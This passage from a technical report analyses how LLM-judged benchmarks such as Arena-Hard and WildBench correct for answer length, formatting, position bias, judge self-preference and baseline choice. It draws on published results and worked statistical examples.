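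Those prompts may differ in other ways. A model might write long answers on subjects it handles well and short ones on subjects it handles poorly. Its longer answers would then win more often even if length had no effect on the judge's verdicts. The regression would attribute those wins to length, overestimate γ and penalise every model that usually writes long answers. LMSYS acknowledged this risk in its analysis, giving the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

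Llama's results with heavy markdown illustrate the problem more clearly, because length hardly changed. Its answers averaged 601 tokens instead of 606, while the density of bold text more than doubled and that of headers tripled. The uncontrolled score barely changed, at 44.9 against 44.5, yet style control put the markdown version almost seven points below the plain one. That gap is fair only if the instruction made the answers worse by almost exactly enough to cancel the formatting's effect on the judge. This is possible, since producing heavy formatting may interfere with solving the problem. But the extra bold text and headers may also have swayed the judge less in these answers than γ implies.

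Without markdown, Gemini scored 17 points below its standard version before style control and 13 points below it afterwards. These results are also hard to interpret, because the four controlled features don't include code blocks, and a model that never uses markdown may stop marking off its code. On a benchmark with so many programming tasks, this could make answers harder to use as well as less attractive.

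Arena-Hard's test cannot distinguish over-correction from worse answers. That would take an experiment in which experts check the detailed and plain answers for errors without knowing which is which, or one that varies the style while keeping the content fixed.

Research on human votes has the same problem. In the French data, models that use more bold text, lists and headers also have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that formatting may sway voters regardless of content, or that stronger models may organise their answers better. Style control removes a bias if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, it removes useful evidence of quality.

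In one comparison with seven capability benchmarks that don't depend on votes, controlling for formatting slightly lowered the ranking's correlation with all seven. The rank correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, fell from 0.717 to 0.703. None of these differences was statistically clear. Adding length and language to the controls lowered the correlation with the index further, to 0.635. These results don't show that style control makes a ranking worse, but they also don't support the idea that a controlled score is a purer measure of capability.

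### Whether a controlled score can be gamed

Li and colleagues concluded that style-controlled scores "cannot be gamed via manipulating response length or markdown usage". Their results support the narrower claim that simply asking a model to write more or add headers doesn't raise its controlled score, since none of the four instructions did so for any of the three models.

However, they didn't test an instruction to be brief, and style control rewards short answers. AlpacaEval's truncation trick shows how far a developer could exploit this. The trick may be less effective on Arena-Hard, because all models share one γ and a single manipulated model has less influence on its value. But a model can still gain by writing less than a user would want if the length penalty is too large.

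A developer can also change features that the regression doesn't measure, such as tone, which none of its four features captures. In the experiment by Feuer and colleagues, a sarcastic tone lowered a model's Arena-Hard score by 96%, so tone evidently affects the judge's verdicts, and a friendlier or more confident tone might raise a score. The chatty instruction lowered Gemini's uncontrolled score by 10 points and its controlled score by 14, but that was only one attempt at one kind of tone.

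Varied vocabulary is another candidate. In the French votes, answers with vocabulary one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% higher odds of winning, a stronger association than for length or any formatting feature in the same regression. Controlling for length wouldn't remove this association, because the measure of variety is almost unrelated to length. Nobody has shown that LLM judges share the preference, but a developer could find out by trial and error.

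Adding more features to the regression is easy. LMSYS suggested including words associated with refusals, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes an arena that controls for loading time, since waiting for an answer can influence a person's judgment. Each addition requires a decision about what counts as style. Refusing a harmless request, for example, is a failure to help, so removing its effect from the score would hide a weakness.

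Length raises the same difficulty because some of it is useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides what a judge rewards into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and the amount of information, which does. The 150-word answer about red wine on a wool jumper is 90 words longer than its 60-word rival, a relative difference of 90/210, or 0.43. The regression applies the same correction whether those 90 words contain a warning about hot water or repeat the first paragraph. A model that consistently adds useful warnings therefore loses some of the credit it deserves.

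The same γ also applies to every kind of task, even though the effect of formatting varies by task. Among French voters, more code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on coding requests but 6.1% lower odds on writing requests. These effects nearly cancelled out across all requests. Bold text mattered much more in single-turn conversations than in longer ones. A coefficient that is right on average can therefore be too high for some prompts and too low for others, and a model could benefit by using heavy formatting only on prompts where it most improves the judge's verdict.

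The correction can be very large. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard version 2, Liu and colleagues list GPT-4.1 mini at 34.3% without style control and OpenThinker2-32B, an open reasoning model, at 35.3%. With style control, GPT-4.1 mini rises to 50.0% and OpenThinker2 drops to 4.2%, the lowest score of all 30 models. Style control therefore divides OpenThinker2's odds of beating the baseline by about 12. The model's confidence interval extends less than one point on either side, but it reflects only the variation between resampled comparisons. It doesn't account for the possibility that length and formatting have a different effect on this model's answers than on other models' answers.

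### Scores that depend on the other models

Because all the models share γ, adding a model to the regression can change the scores of existing models. AlpacaEval avoids this by fitting each model separately and keeping the estimates of prompt difficulty fixed. Arena-Hard's approach gives the regression much more data on the effects of style, but a model's controlled score is relative to the other models in the regression.

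*RSI Arena* shows how much the coefficients can differ between groups. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people compared the chatbots. The agents then used those votes to train improved versions, which people judged in a second round. The table gives the style coefficients for each round, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | First round | Second round |
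|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The intervals for the two rounds overlap, so the changes between them could be due to chance. But the coefficient for lists was clearly higher in both rounds than on Chatbot Arena. The voters and their questions also differed, so the models may not be the only cause of this gap. Whatever the cause, a developer can't simply take γ from one leaderboard and apply it to another.

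Small changes of this kind may have occurred on Arena-Hard. For version 0.1 with style control, LMArena listed the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 82.0 in October 2024 and at 82.2 in November. Other models' scores moved by similar amounts. Adding new models and refitting the regression would produce such shifts, but other changes to the calculation could too.

The discrepancy is larger for GPT-4.1 mini on version 2's hard prompts, where style-controlled scores of both 48.6 and 51.3 have been reported. The higher score comes from Liu and colleagues, who added two models of their own to 28 with existing results. They had trained both to score well with an LLM judge, so style may have been related to success in an unusual way in those models' answers, which could have changed γ for every model. But the 2.7-point gap is more than ten times as large as the changes in LMArena's tables,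 and the origin of the lower score is unclear. A different judge or a different version of the code could also explain the gap. Testing whether the two added models caused it would require refitting the regression on the same verdicts with and without them.

The choice of features can matter more than the choice of models. In the French data, controlling for formatting alone moved GPT-5.3 up 18 places, while controlling for length and language as well moved it up 43. The broader correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the original and controlled rankings side by side so readers can see which positions depend on the correction.

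*RSI Arena* reports ratings for its own models both with and without style control. In the first round, NVIDIA's official chatbot led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161, but with style control the ratings were 1,095 and 1,094. Readers need both sets of ratings to see that people preferred NVIDIA's answers and that length and formatting could account for almost the entire lead.

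## How WildBench's length penalty works

WildBench's length penalty changes individual verdicts before averaging them, rather than correcting for length with a regression. If the judge finds one answer slightly better, and that answer is more than K characters longer than the other, the verdict becomes a tie. A verdict of "much better" stands regardless of length. Lin and colleagues recommend a K of 500 characters, roughly 85 English words. Setting K to infinity turns the penalty off.

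The table applies the rule at K = 500 to four comparisons between a tested model and a baseline.

| Verdict on the tested model's answer | Its length | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 800 characters longer | +0.5 | 0 |
| Much better | 3,000 characters longer | +1 | +1 |
| Slightly better | 450 characters longer | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Slightly worse | Longer than the baseline's | −0.5 | −0.5 |
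| Average | | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The length penalty changes only the first verdict. It doesn't apply to the last comparison, because the shorter answer won. The model's reward falls from 37.5 to 25 on the leaderboard's scale.

If the tested model loses slightly to a baseline answer that is 800 characters longer, the rule also turns that loss into a tie, raising the reward for the task from −0.5 to 0. Because the rule applies equally to both models, swapping them only reverses the sign of the reward, and a model compared with itself still gets 0. Dubois and colleagues wanted any correction to AlpacaEval's win rates to keep the equivalent properties.

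Small differences on the leaderboard can depend on the penalty. If it cancels slight wins in 2% of a model's comparisons, the model's reward falls by one point, which is more than Llama 3 70B's 0.9-point lead over Claude 3 Opus.

### What the rule assumes

The penalty turns every slight win by a much longer answer into a tie, on the assumption that length bias caused the win. This is correct when the two answers are equally good and the judge preferred one for its length, but if the judge has no length bias, the rule introduces a bias towards short answers.

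Suppose an unbiased judge makes 100 comparisons in which the tested model's answer is always more than 500 characters longer, and rates that answer slightly better 50 times and slightly worse 50 times. The model's reward should be 0, but the penalty cancels the 50 wins and keeps the 50 losses, so the reward is −25. Even with 90 slight wins and 10 slight losses, the model would score −5, compared with +40 without the penalty. Real results are less extreme because they include large wins and smaller gaps in length, but the rule still favours shorter answers.

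The leaderboard lets visitors choose K. Lin and colleagues suggest a smaller value for people who prefer concise answers and care less about matching Chatbot Arena's ranking, so the right value depends partly on what the reader wants from the score.

The penalty can also cancel a win that the user's instructions justify. The G20 summit prompt asked for an essay of more than 1,200 words. If one model writes 1,250 words and another 1,100, the judge might slightly prefer the first because it meets the requirement. The extra 150 words come to about 900 characters, so the penalty would turn the win into a tie.

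### The evidence for 500 characters

Lin and colleagues tried K at 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and infinity, and chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation with human judgments. They compared WB-Reward with Chatbot Arena's ratings on hard English prompts from May 2024. They published correlations only for 500 and infinity, which means no penalty. Each cell below shows the correlation without the penalty, then the correlation at K = 500.

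| Baseline | Correlation, 14 models | Correlation, top 6 models | Rank correlation, 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | 0.973 → 0.976 | 0.984 → 0.984 | 0.978 → 0.974 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.961 → 0.973 | 0.974 → 0.992 | 0.965 → 0.969 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.974 → 0.976 | 0.985 → 0.973 | 0.982 → 0.974 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.965 → 0.969 | 0.976 → 0.977 | 0.965 → 0.961 |

When the three baselines are averaged, as in the official metric, the penalty raises the ordinary correlation by 0.003 and lowers the rank correlation by 0.004. Both changes are tiny. With 14 models, a correlation of 0.976 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.92 to 0.99, and 0.004 is the smallest step the rank correlation can take. WB-Reward orders 4 of the 91 pairs of models differently from the voters with or without the penalty, so Kendall's tau, which measures agreement on the order of pairs, stays at 0.912.

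The results with single baselines are inconclusive. The ordinary correlation over 14 models rises for all three baselines, but these results aren't independent because they use the same models and human ratings. The rank correlation rises with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline and falls with the other two. Among the top six models, the largest gain (with GPT-4 Turbo) and the largest loss (with Haiku) are similar in size.

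These results suggest that a K of 500 does no visible harm to WildBench's agreement with voters, but they can't show that 500 is better than 200 or 1,000. One of the five values had to come out highest even if all of them worked equally well, and Lin and colleagues chose that value using the same models on which they then reported its correlation. A fair test would choose K on one group of models and measure the correlation on another.

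The penalty also has little to correct among the 14 models. On WildBench's leaderboard from September 2024, 12 of them wrote between about 2,400 and 3,150 characters on average. The other two, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, wrote fewer than 1,800 and were already among the weakest. The test included no model like the version of Gemma 2 9B with extra preference training, which averaged 4,277 characters. The penalty could help or hurt much more with such models.

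Agreement with voters is also an odd way to measure whether length bias has been removed, because voters on Chatbot Arena favour longer answers too. A perfect correction might therefore lower the correlation. Average answer length has a correlation of 0.554 with the voters' ratings of these 14 models, although better models may write more. Testing with padded answers of known quality, like those in the controlled tests of judges, would show more directly whether a given K removes undeserved wins without removing deserved ones.

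### Long answers near the bottom of the leaderboard

Lin and colleagues also argue that WildBench's evaluation "is not biased towards longer responses", even without the penalty. They give two examples from a leaderboard of 40 models. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B wrote answers of almost the same average length, 2,965 and 2,983 characters, but ranked 33rd and 5th. Yi-1.5-6B wrote the fourth-longest answers, at 3,322 characters, but ranked 29th.

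The examples show that length doesn't decide the ranking, but they don't show that it has no effect. The two Llama models can't reveal a length bias, because a judge that rewarded length would reward both equally. Yi's low rank shows only that its long answers didn't make up for its weaknesses. If length had added ten points to Yi's reward of −24.3, Yi would have scored −34.3 without them, below GPT-3.5 Turbo at −33.5. Yi would be near the bottom in either case, so we can't infer from its rank whether the judge rewarded its length.

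Other results on the same leaderboard suggest that length may have mattered. Chatbot Arena's voters gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a rating of 1,105, well above Mistral 7B (1,071), Llama 2 70B (1,070) and Qwen1.5 7B (1,059). WB-Reward without the penalty instead puts GPT-3.5 at least 6.5 points behind all three. GPT-3.5's answers averaged 1,844 characters on the September leaderboard, while the other models' answers averaged between 2,500 and 3,150. A length bias would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove there was one, because WildBench's tasks often set many conditions and a short answer is more likely to miss some of them.

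### WB-Score has no length penalty

The penalty applies only to WB-Reward. WB-Score grades one answer at a time, so there is no slight win over a shorter answer to cancel. Later users, including HELM, have mostly adopted WB-Score, which limits the penalty's practical importance. The quick-start instructions that Lin and colleagues published with their code also run only WB-Score, so a researcher who follows them gets a result with no correction for length.

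*DRIFT* (2025), a paper on training models from users' complaints, shows why this could matter. One of its models, with 14 billion parameters, scored 59.27 on WildBench's task-averaged score, almost level with GPT-4o at 59.30 and ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 54.70. The model's answers averaged 4,275 characters, compared with 3,724 for GPT-4o and 2,912 for Claude. The training may have made the answers better, longer or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

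Scores for single answers can rise with length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, normal and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek's median answer grew from 506 to 1,905 characters and Qwen's from 824 to 2,519, and both models' scores rose too. The researchers used the slope of score against length to adjust the scores of all ten models they tested. Because the slope came from only two models, they call the adjustment a sensitivity analysis and don't treat it as removing the influence of length. The slope also reflects changes in content, since asking for more detail changes what an answer contains as well as its length.

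A detailed answer key may reduce judges' bias toward longer answers. In a study of 24 exam questions, *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Jhen-Ke Lin, 2026) found that longer answers to the same question tended to get higher marks, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7. But a comparison across the models that wrote the answers gave no evidence that the judges were rewarding length. Most of the questions came with an official answer, and when Lin removed it, scores rose and judges agreed less. WildBench's checklists don't supply an official answer, so the finding may not apply to WB-Score.

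WB-Elo, the metric derived from WB-Score's grades, has a length-controlled version on the September 2024 leaderboard, but neither the paper nor *WB-Elo Computation* describes how it works. Length control lowered GPT-4o's rating by about 10 points and raised Gemma 7B's by about 25, as their answer lengths would suggest. But it also raised Neo-7B-Instruct-ExPO's rating by about 11, even though its answers averaged 4,107 characters. In general, strong models' ratings fell and weak models' ratings rose. A correction that creates more ties would have this effect, so the change in a model's rating doesn't show how much the length of its answers had helped it.

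### A threshold compared with a regression

The penalty is much easier to check than a regression. Anyone with the verdict and the two answers can count the characters and see why a win became a tie. The result also doesn't depend on which other models are on the leaderboard, whereas adding a model to Arena-Hard's regression can change every other model's score.

WildBench's rule also works for a model whose answers are always long, because it doesn't estimate the effect of length. A regression that estimates this effect needs both longer and shorter answers from the model, a condition that statisticians call positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval never checks this condition, and suggests prompting models for shorter or longer answers when it isn't met.

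WildBench's length penalty is a fixed rule, so it can't adapt to the judge. If WildBench replaced GPT-4 Turbo with a judge that had no length bias, a regression would estimate a length effect near zero and leave the scores almost unchanged. The penalty would still cancel every slight win in which the winning answer was longer by more than the threshold. With a more biased judge, the penalty would miss cases in which length turned a slight win into a large one.

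Because the threshold is sharp, a slightly better answer earns the full +0.5 if it is 500 characters longer than the other answer, but nothing if it is 501 characters longer. The threshold is also the same for answers of any size, even though an extra 501 characters would almost triple a 300-character answer and lengthen a 6,000-character essay by only 8%. Defining K as a percentage would fix this without making the rule much harder to understand.

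The penalty has almost no effect on formatting. Bolding a phrase in markdown adds four characters, so 20 bold phrases add only 80. The regression that LMSYS introduced for Chatbot Arena controls for formatting as well as length.

Direct comparisons between penalties and regressions are rare. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) tested both on 33 reward models, using pairs in which the better answer was known. A simple length penalty improved accuracy noticeably. The best method, which used a local regression, raised it by 3.11 points on average and lowered it for only four models, by about a point at most. These results are better evidence than a correlation with voters' ratings, but they come from reward models, and the penalty tested wasn't WildBench's.

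Scores can also change with length when a benchmark uses a regression to control for it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey length limits and then varied the limit. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval ranged from 23% to 29%.

A gradual penalty would avoid the sudden jump at K and could also work for single answers. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark of medical answers, deducts 0.0000294 for each character beyond 2,000, so an answer of 3,000 characters loses about 0.03, according to *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a diagnostic system tested on it. In response, the system's developers told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, which cut its average answer from 4,383 to 2,789. They had also found that its answers below 2,000 characters scored worst because they left out necessary content, which was a reason not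 to aim lower. Developers could aim for WildBench's threshold in the same way, though they would have three baseline answers of different lengths to match on every task.

Another option is to prevent large differences in length before the judge sees the answers. AdapAlpaca, the method proposed in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, compares each answer with a reference answer in the same length range. The judge's verdict then needs no adjustment, but the benchmark must have reference answers of similar quality in several lengths for every prompt.

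## Answer order, the judge's own model family and the choice of baseline

Even after correction for length and formatting, a judge may favour the answer shown first or last, or one written by itself or a related model. A model's score also depends on which judge and baseline the benchmark uses.

### Judging each pair in both orders

Experimenters measure position bias by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. A judge that goes by content picks the same answer both times, while one that favors the first or second position switches answers when the order changes.

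Zheng and colleagues ran this test in 2023 on MT-Bench questions. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude v1 on 23.8%, and all three tended to favour the first answer. The test was hard because GPT-3.5 had written both answers in every pair and they differed little in quality.

Arena-Hard counts the verdicts from both orders, which cancels a constant lean. Suppose the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's by q, and the judge adds a bonus b to whichever answer comes first. The tested model's chances are then:

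- sigmoid(q + b) when its answer comes first
- sigmoid(q − b) when its answer comes second

If the answers are equally good (q = 0) and b is 2, the tested model wins 88% of the time when its answer comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 50%, as it should be. But if q is 1, an unbiased judge would prefer the tested model 73% of the time, while the biased judge prefers it 95% of the time when its answer comes first and 27% when it comes second, for an average of 61%. Averaging the two orders keeps the bias from favouring either model, but the result still understates the real difference between them.

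It can also create false ties. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the usual advice to record a tie when the two verdicts conflict. Such a tie may mean that the answers are equally good, or that their order affected the verdicts more than their content did. Arena-Hard instead keeps both verdicts, which don't always cancel because significant verdicts get triple weight. If the judge rates the tested model's answer significantly better in one order and slightly worse in the other, the model gets 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, for that prompt.

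A judge's constant bias toward one position distorts scores more than rankings if every model faces the same baseline in the same position. Arena-Hard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.947 when Li and colleagues judged each prompt once, with the baseline first, and 0.932 when they judged it in both orders, so the second order did not visibly improve the ranking's accuracy. Separability rose from 80.5% to 87.4%, probably because using both orders doubles the number of verdicts and so reduces noise.

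### Position bias in recent judges

Position bias can still be severe when the answers are long. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had eight judges compare answers in two tasks, creative writing (about 3,500 tokens on average) and clinical research reviews (about 4,800). The table shows how often each judge contradicted itself when the order of the answers was swapped.

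| Judge | Creative writing | Clinical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 21.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

A judge that chose at random, with no preference for either position, would contradict itself half the time. GPT-4o mini's rate of 78.7% is too high to be explained this way. A judge that ignored the content would have to pick the same position about 88% of the time to reach that rate. GPT-5.2's rates are close to 50%, so they could reflect a preference for one position, near-random choices or both.

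Consistent judges weren't necessarily accurate. Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself least on creative writing, but it agreed with the experts' preferences only 55.9% of the time, compared with 51.1% for GPT-4o mini. The answers were several times longer than typical Arena-Hard answers (about 600 tokens), so the rates may be lower on Arena-Hard.

Judges differ in which position they favour and how strongly. *BayesJudge* (2026) showed judges pairs of news summaries from SummEval in both orders and counted their choices when the verdict changed with the order. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second summary both times in 794 cases and the first in one. GPT-4o mini also favoured the second, by 273 cases to 27, as did DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 68 to 38. The judges of 2023 had favoured the first answer, so a benchmark can't correct for position bias by applying the same adjustment to every judge.

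Grading one answer at a time doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a judge may favour a score for its place in the list of possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested this with a five-point scale, collecting ten judgements of each item. In 8 of 12 comparisons, judges agreed better with human grades when the order of the scores was varied in a balanced way than when it was fixed. The improvement was mainly for judges with a strong bias, and balancing the order never clearly reduced agreement. Random orders worked almost as well. WildBench's instructions for WB-Score always list the grades from lowest to highest.

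### Separating self-preference from quality

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality merits. It is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may actually be better. If GPT-4 prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's 90% of the time, its answers could be better that often.

Panickssery and colleagues (2024) studied self-preference in news summaries and found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. This raised the concern that judges favour text because they recognise it as their own. But recognition and preference could also be correlated because both depend on the same features of style.

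One way to account for answer quality is to compare the judge's verdicts with those of other models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as "gold judges". If a model prefers its own answers 60% of the time but the gold judges prefer them 50% of the time, the 10-point gap suggests self-preference. The study found that both an answer's style and a judge's training data affect the size of the bias. The gold judges may share some of the judge's preferences, in which case the gap would understate the bias.

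Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out another problem. A judge often picks its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, and it might pick anyone's wrong answer just as often. They therefore ran each comparison twice:

1. The judge compares its own inferior answer with a better one from a reference model.
2. The judge compares the same better answer with an inferior one from a third model.

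Self-preference is the difference between how often a judge chooses its own inferior answers and how often it chooses other models' inferior answers. On MMLU questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose its own inferior answers 65.4% of the time and other models' about 42% of the time, so its self-preference was about 23 percentage points.

Over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction. In a repeat of the experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' inferior summaries. This is strong evidence against the earlier interpretation, although another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior.

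Judges varied widely around this average. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models showed no self-preference, while the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions showed a self-preference of 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. Gemma 2 9B showed 22.9 points. The method may also miss a judge's preference for its whole model family. If the third model is from the same family as the judge, a preference for the family's style raises both rates and cancels out.

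In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of knowing who wrote an answer by having judges score selections instead of written text, so that style couldn't reveal the author. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Arena-Hard calls the answers A and B, which avoids this effect unless an answer mentions the model's name.

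Newer models can still rate themselves unusually highly. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer MT-Bench questions and grade all the answers out of ten. GPT-5.2 scored itself 0.47 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash, while the three judges from other developers scored it an average of 0.16 points lower. The study also used MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions scored from 1 to 5, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored itself 1.45 points higher than GPT-5.2. The three judges from other developers gave it an average lead of 0.25. Most judges agreed that Claude was best, but no other judge gave it nearly as large a lead.

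Qwen 2.5 7B's scores on MT-Bench show why Roytburg and colleagues wanted a control. The model ranked itself joint first, although the five judges' average put it last. But it gave all five models scores between 7.87 and 8.02, so it may have been unable to tell good answers from bad ones, rather than favoring its own.

### GPT and Claude models under a GPT judge

Arena-Hard's original judge, GPT-4 Turbo, could favour other OpenAI models. To check, Li and colleagues compared its ranking of nine models with Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard prompts, then repeated the comparison with an ensemble that combined the verdicts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A positive number in the table means the judge ranked the model higher than human voters did.

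| Model | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Two-judge ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | +1 | +1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0 | −2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | +1 | −1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | +1 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1 | −1 |
| Claude 2.0 | −2 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | −1 | +3 |

According to the paper, GPT models rose by 0.6 places on average with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and Claude models fell by 0.8. With the ensemble as the judge, GPT models fell by 0.4 and Claude models rose by 0.4. Both Claude averages are slightly wrong, apparently because the researchers divided by five models instead of four. The correct figures are a fall of 1.0 and a rise of 0.5.

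The pattern under GPT-4 Turbo would be unusual if the shifts were unrelated to the developer. Of the 126 ways to pick four of these nine models, only 3 give a total as low as the four Claude models'. But several of the models are versions of one another, so they provide less evidence than nine unrelated models would. Style might also explain the pattern. Length control raised Claude 2.1's AlpacaEval score by almost ten points, which suggests that judges had marked it down for short answers.

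The ensemble balanced the errors more evenly between too high and too low, but their total size, ignoring direction, rose from 7 places under GPT-4 Turbo to 8 across the nine shifts. Claude 2.1 went from one place too low to three places too high.

A judge's preference for its own model family would give that family an advantage even if the baseline came from another developer. If an OpenAI judge favours OpenAI answers and the baseline is also an OpenAI model, the preference cancels out for the OpenAI models being tested but lowers the scores of other developers' models. If the baseline comes from another developer, the preference raises the scores of OpenAI's models and leaves the others unaffected.

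### Why the judge mattered on Arena-Hard but not on WildBench

Li and colleagues found large differences between judges when they ranked 20 models and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking.

| Judge | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.705 | 81.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.770 | 83.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 | 87.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.952 | 82.1% |
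| GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.965 | 89.5% |

On WildBench, by contrast, the choice of judge barely affected the ranking. Lin and colleagues published no figures for this comparison, so the judges may still have differed by amounts that would matter on Arena-Hard. The contrast probably isn't due to which judges were tested, because both teams used Claude 3 Opus and a version of GPT-4, which differed widely as judges on Arena-Hard.

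WildBench's checklists are a plausible explanation, because they give every judge the same things to look for. Results from Zhu and colleagues fit this. Four of the five judges ranked the models identically on MindEval, which has detailed clinical criteria. On MT-Bench, which has only general instructions, the judges put three different models first. On average, a judge's ranking correlated with the panel's at 0.94 on MindEval and 0.76 on MT-Bench.

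However, the MindEval models' average scores also covered almost half of the scale, compared with less than a fifth on MT-Bench, and judges agree more easily about large differences. All five judges put GPT-5.2 ahead of Gemini 3 Flash on MindEval even though the two were less than 0.1 points apart, which gives some support to the checklist explanation.

Prompt difficulty may also matter. Judging answers to Arena-Hard's technical problems requires spotting errors, which could explain Llama's weak result. It explains Claude's less well, because Claude often identified errors but rated them as minor. A checklist item on whether the code works might have reduced that leniency. Running the same judges on WildBench with and without its checklists, and publishing each ranking, would test this.

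### Rotating the judges

Using several judges reduces the influence of any one of them, but HELM has three judges grade every answer, which triples the number of grades. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges instead. The benchmark shuffles its tasks, then assigns one to each judge in turn until none are left. With 1,000 tasks and five judges, each judge grades 200 answers per model, and the total stays at 1,000 grades per model.

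The method treats each grade as a sum:

grade = the model's panel average + task effect + answer effect + judge offset + noise

The panel average is the average score that all the judges would give the model. The answer effect is the variation between the model's answers to the same task. A judge's offset is the difference between its usual grade for that model and the panel average, so the offsets add up to zero. Suppose three judges have offsets of +0.6, 0 and −0.6 for a model whose panel average is 7. The first judge alone would give it 7.6 however many tasks it graded. With rotation, each offset counts equally often, so the score is 7.

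An offset that is the same for every model doesn't change the ranking. Zhu and colleagues estimate offsets separately for each model, so their offsets also include a judge's preference for particular models, which does change the ranking. On MT-Bench, the offsets for Qwen 2.5 7B had a standard deviation of about one point out of ten, roughly five times the noise from all other sources.

The team then compared four ways of allocating five grades per MT-Bench question and measured how often each picked a different top model than the full panel did.

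| Use of five grades per question | Different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge grades five answers | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each of five answers | 32.8% |
| All five judges grade one answer | 27.2% |
| Judges rotate over five answers | 20.0% |

Rotation beats having all five judges grade one answer because it samples five different answers by the model. With 50 grades per question, rotation's error rate fell to 0.2%, while the single judge's stayed at about 50%. These rates somewhat overstate how much the choice of judge matters, because the panel's top two models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, were only 0.03 points apart. On MindEval, a single judge picked a different winner from the panel about 20% of the time, while all three multi-judge methods always picked the panel's winner.

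Rotation can't remove a bias that all the judges share. If all five overrate long answers, the panel's average scores for those answers will be too high. Rotation also only reduces self-preference. If one of the five judges gives its own model an extra point, that model's average still rises by 0.2 points, while a model whose developer has no judge on the panel gains nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested only grades for single answers. In a pairwise benchmark such as Arena-Hard, the same judge would have to compare each pair in both orders for its position bias to cancel.

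### Strong, weak and middling baselines

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) collected 22 models' answers to Arena-Hard version 2. They had five judges compare every pair of models on all 750 prompts, for a total of about 866,000 comparisons. They then ranked the models using each of the 22 in turn as the baseline, counting only the comparisons with that baseline.

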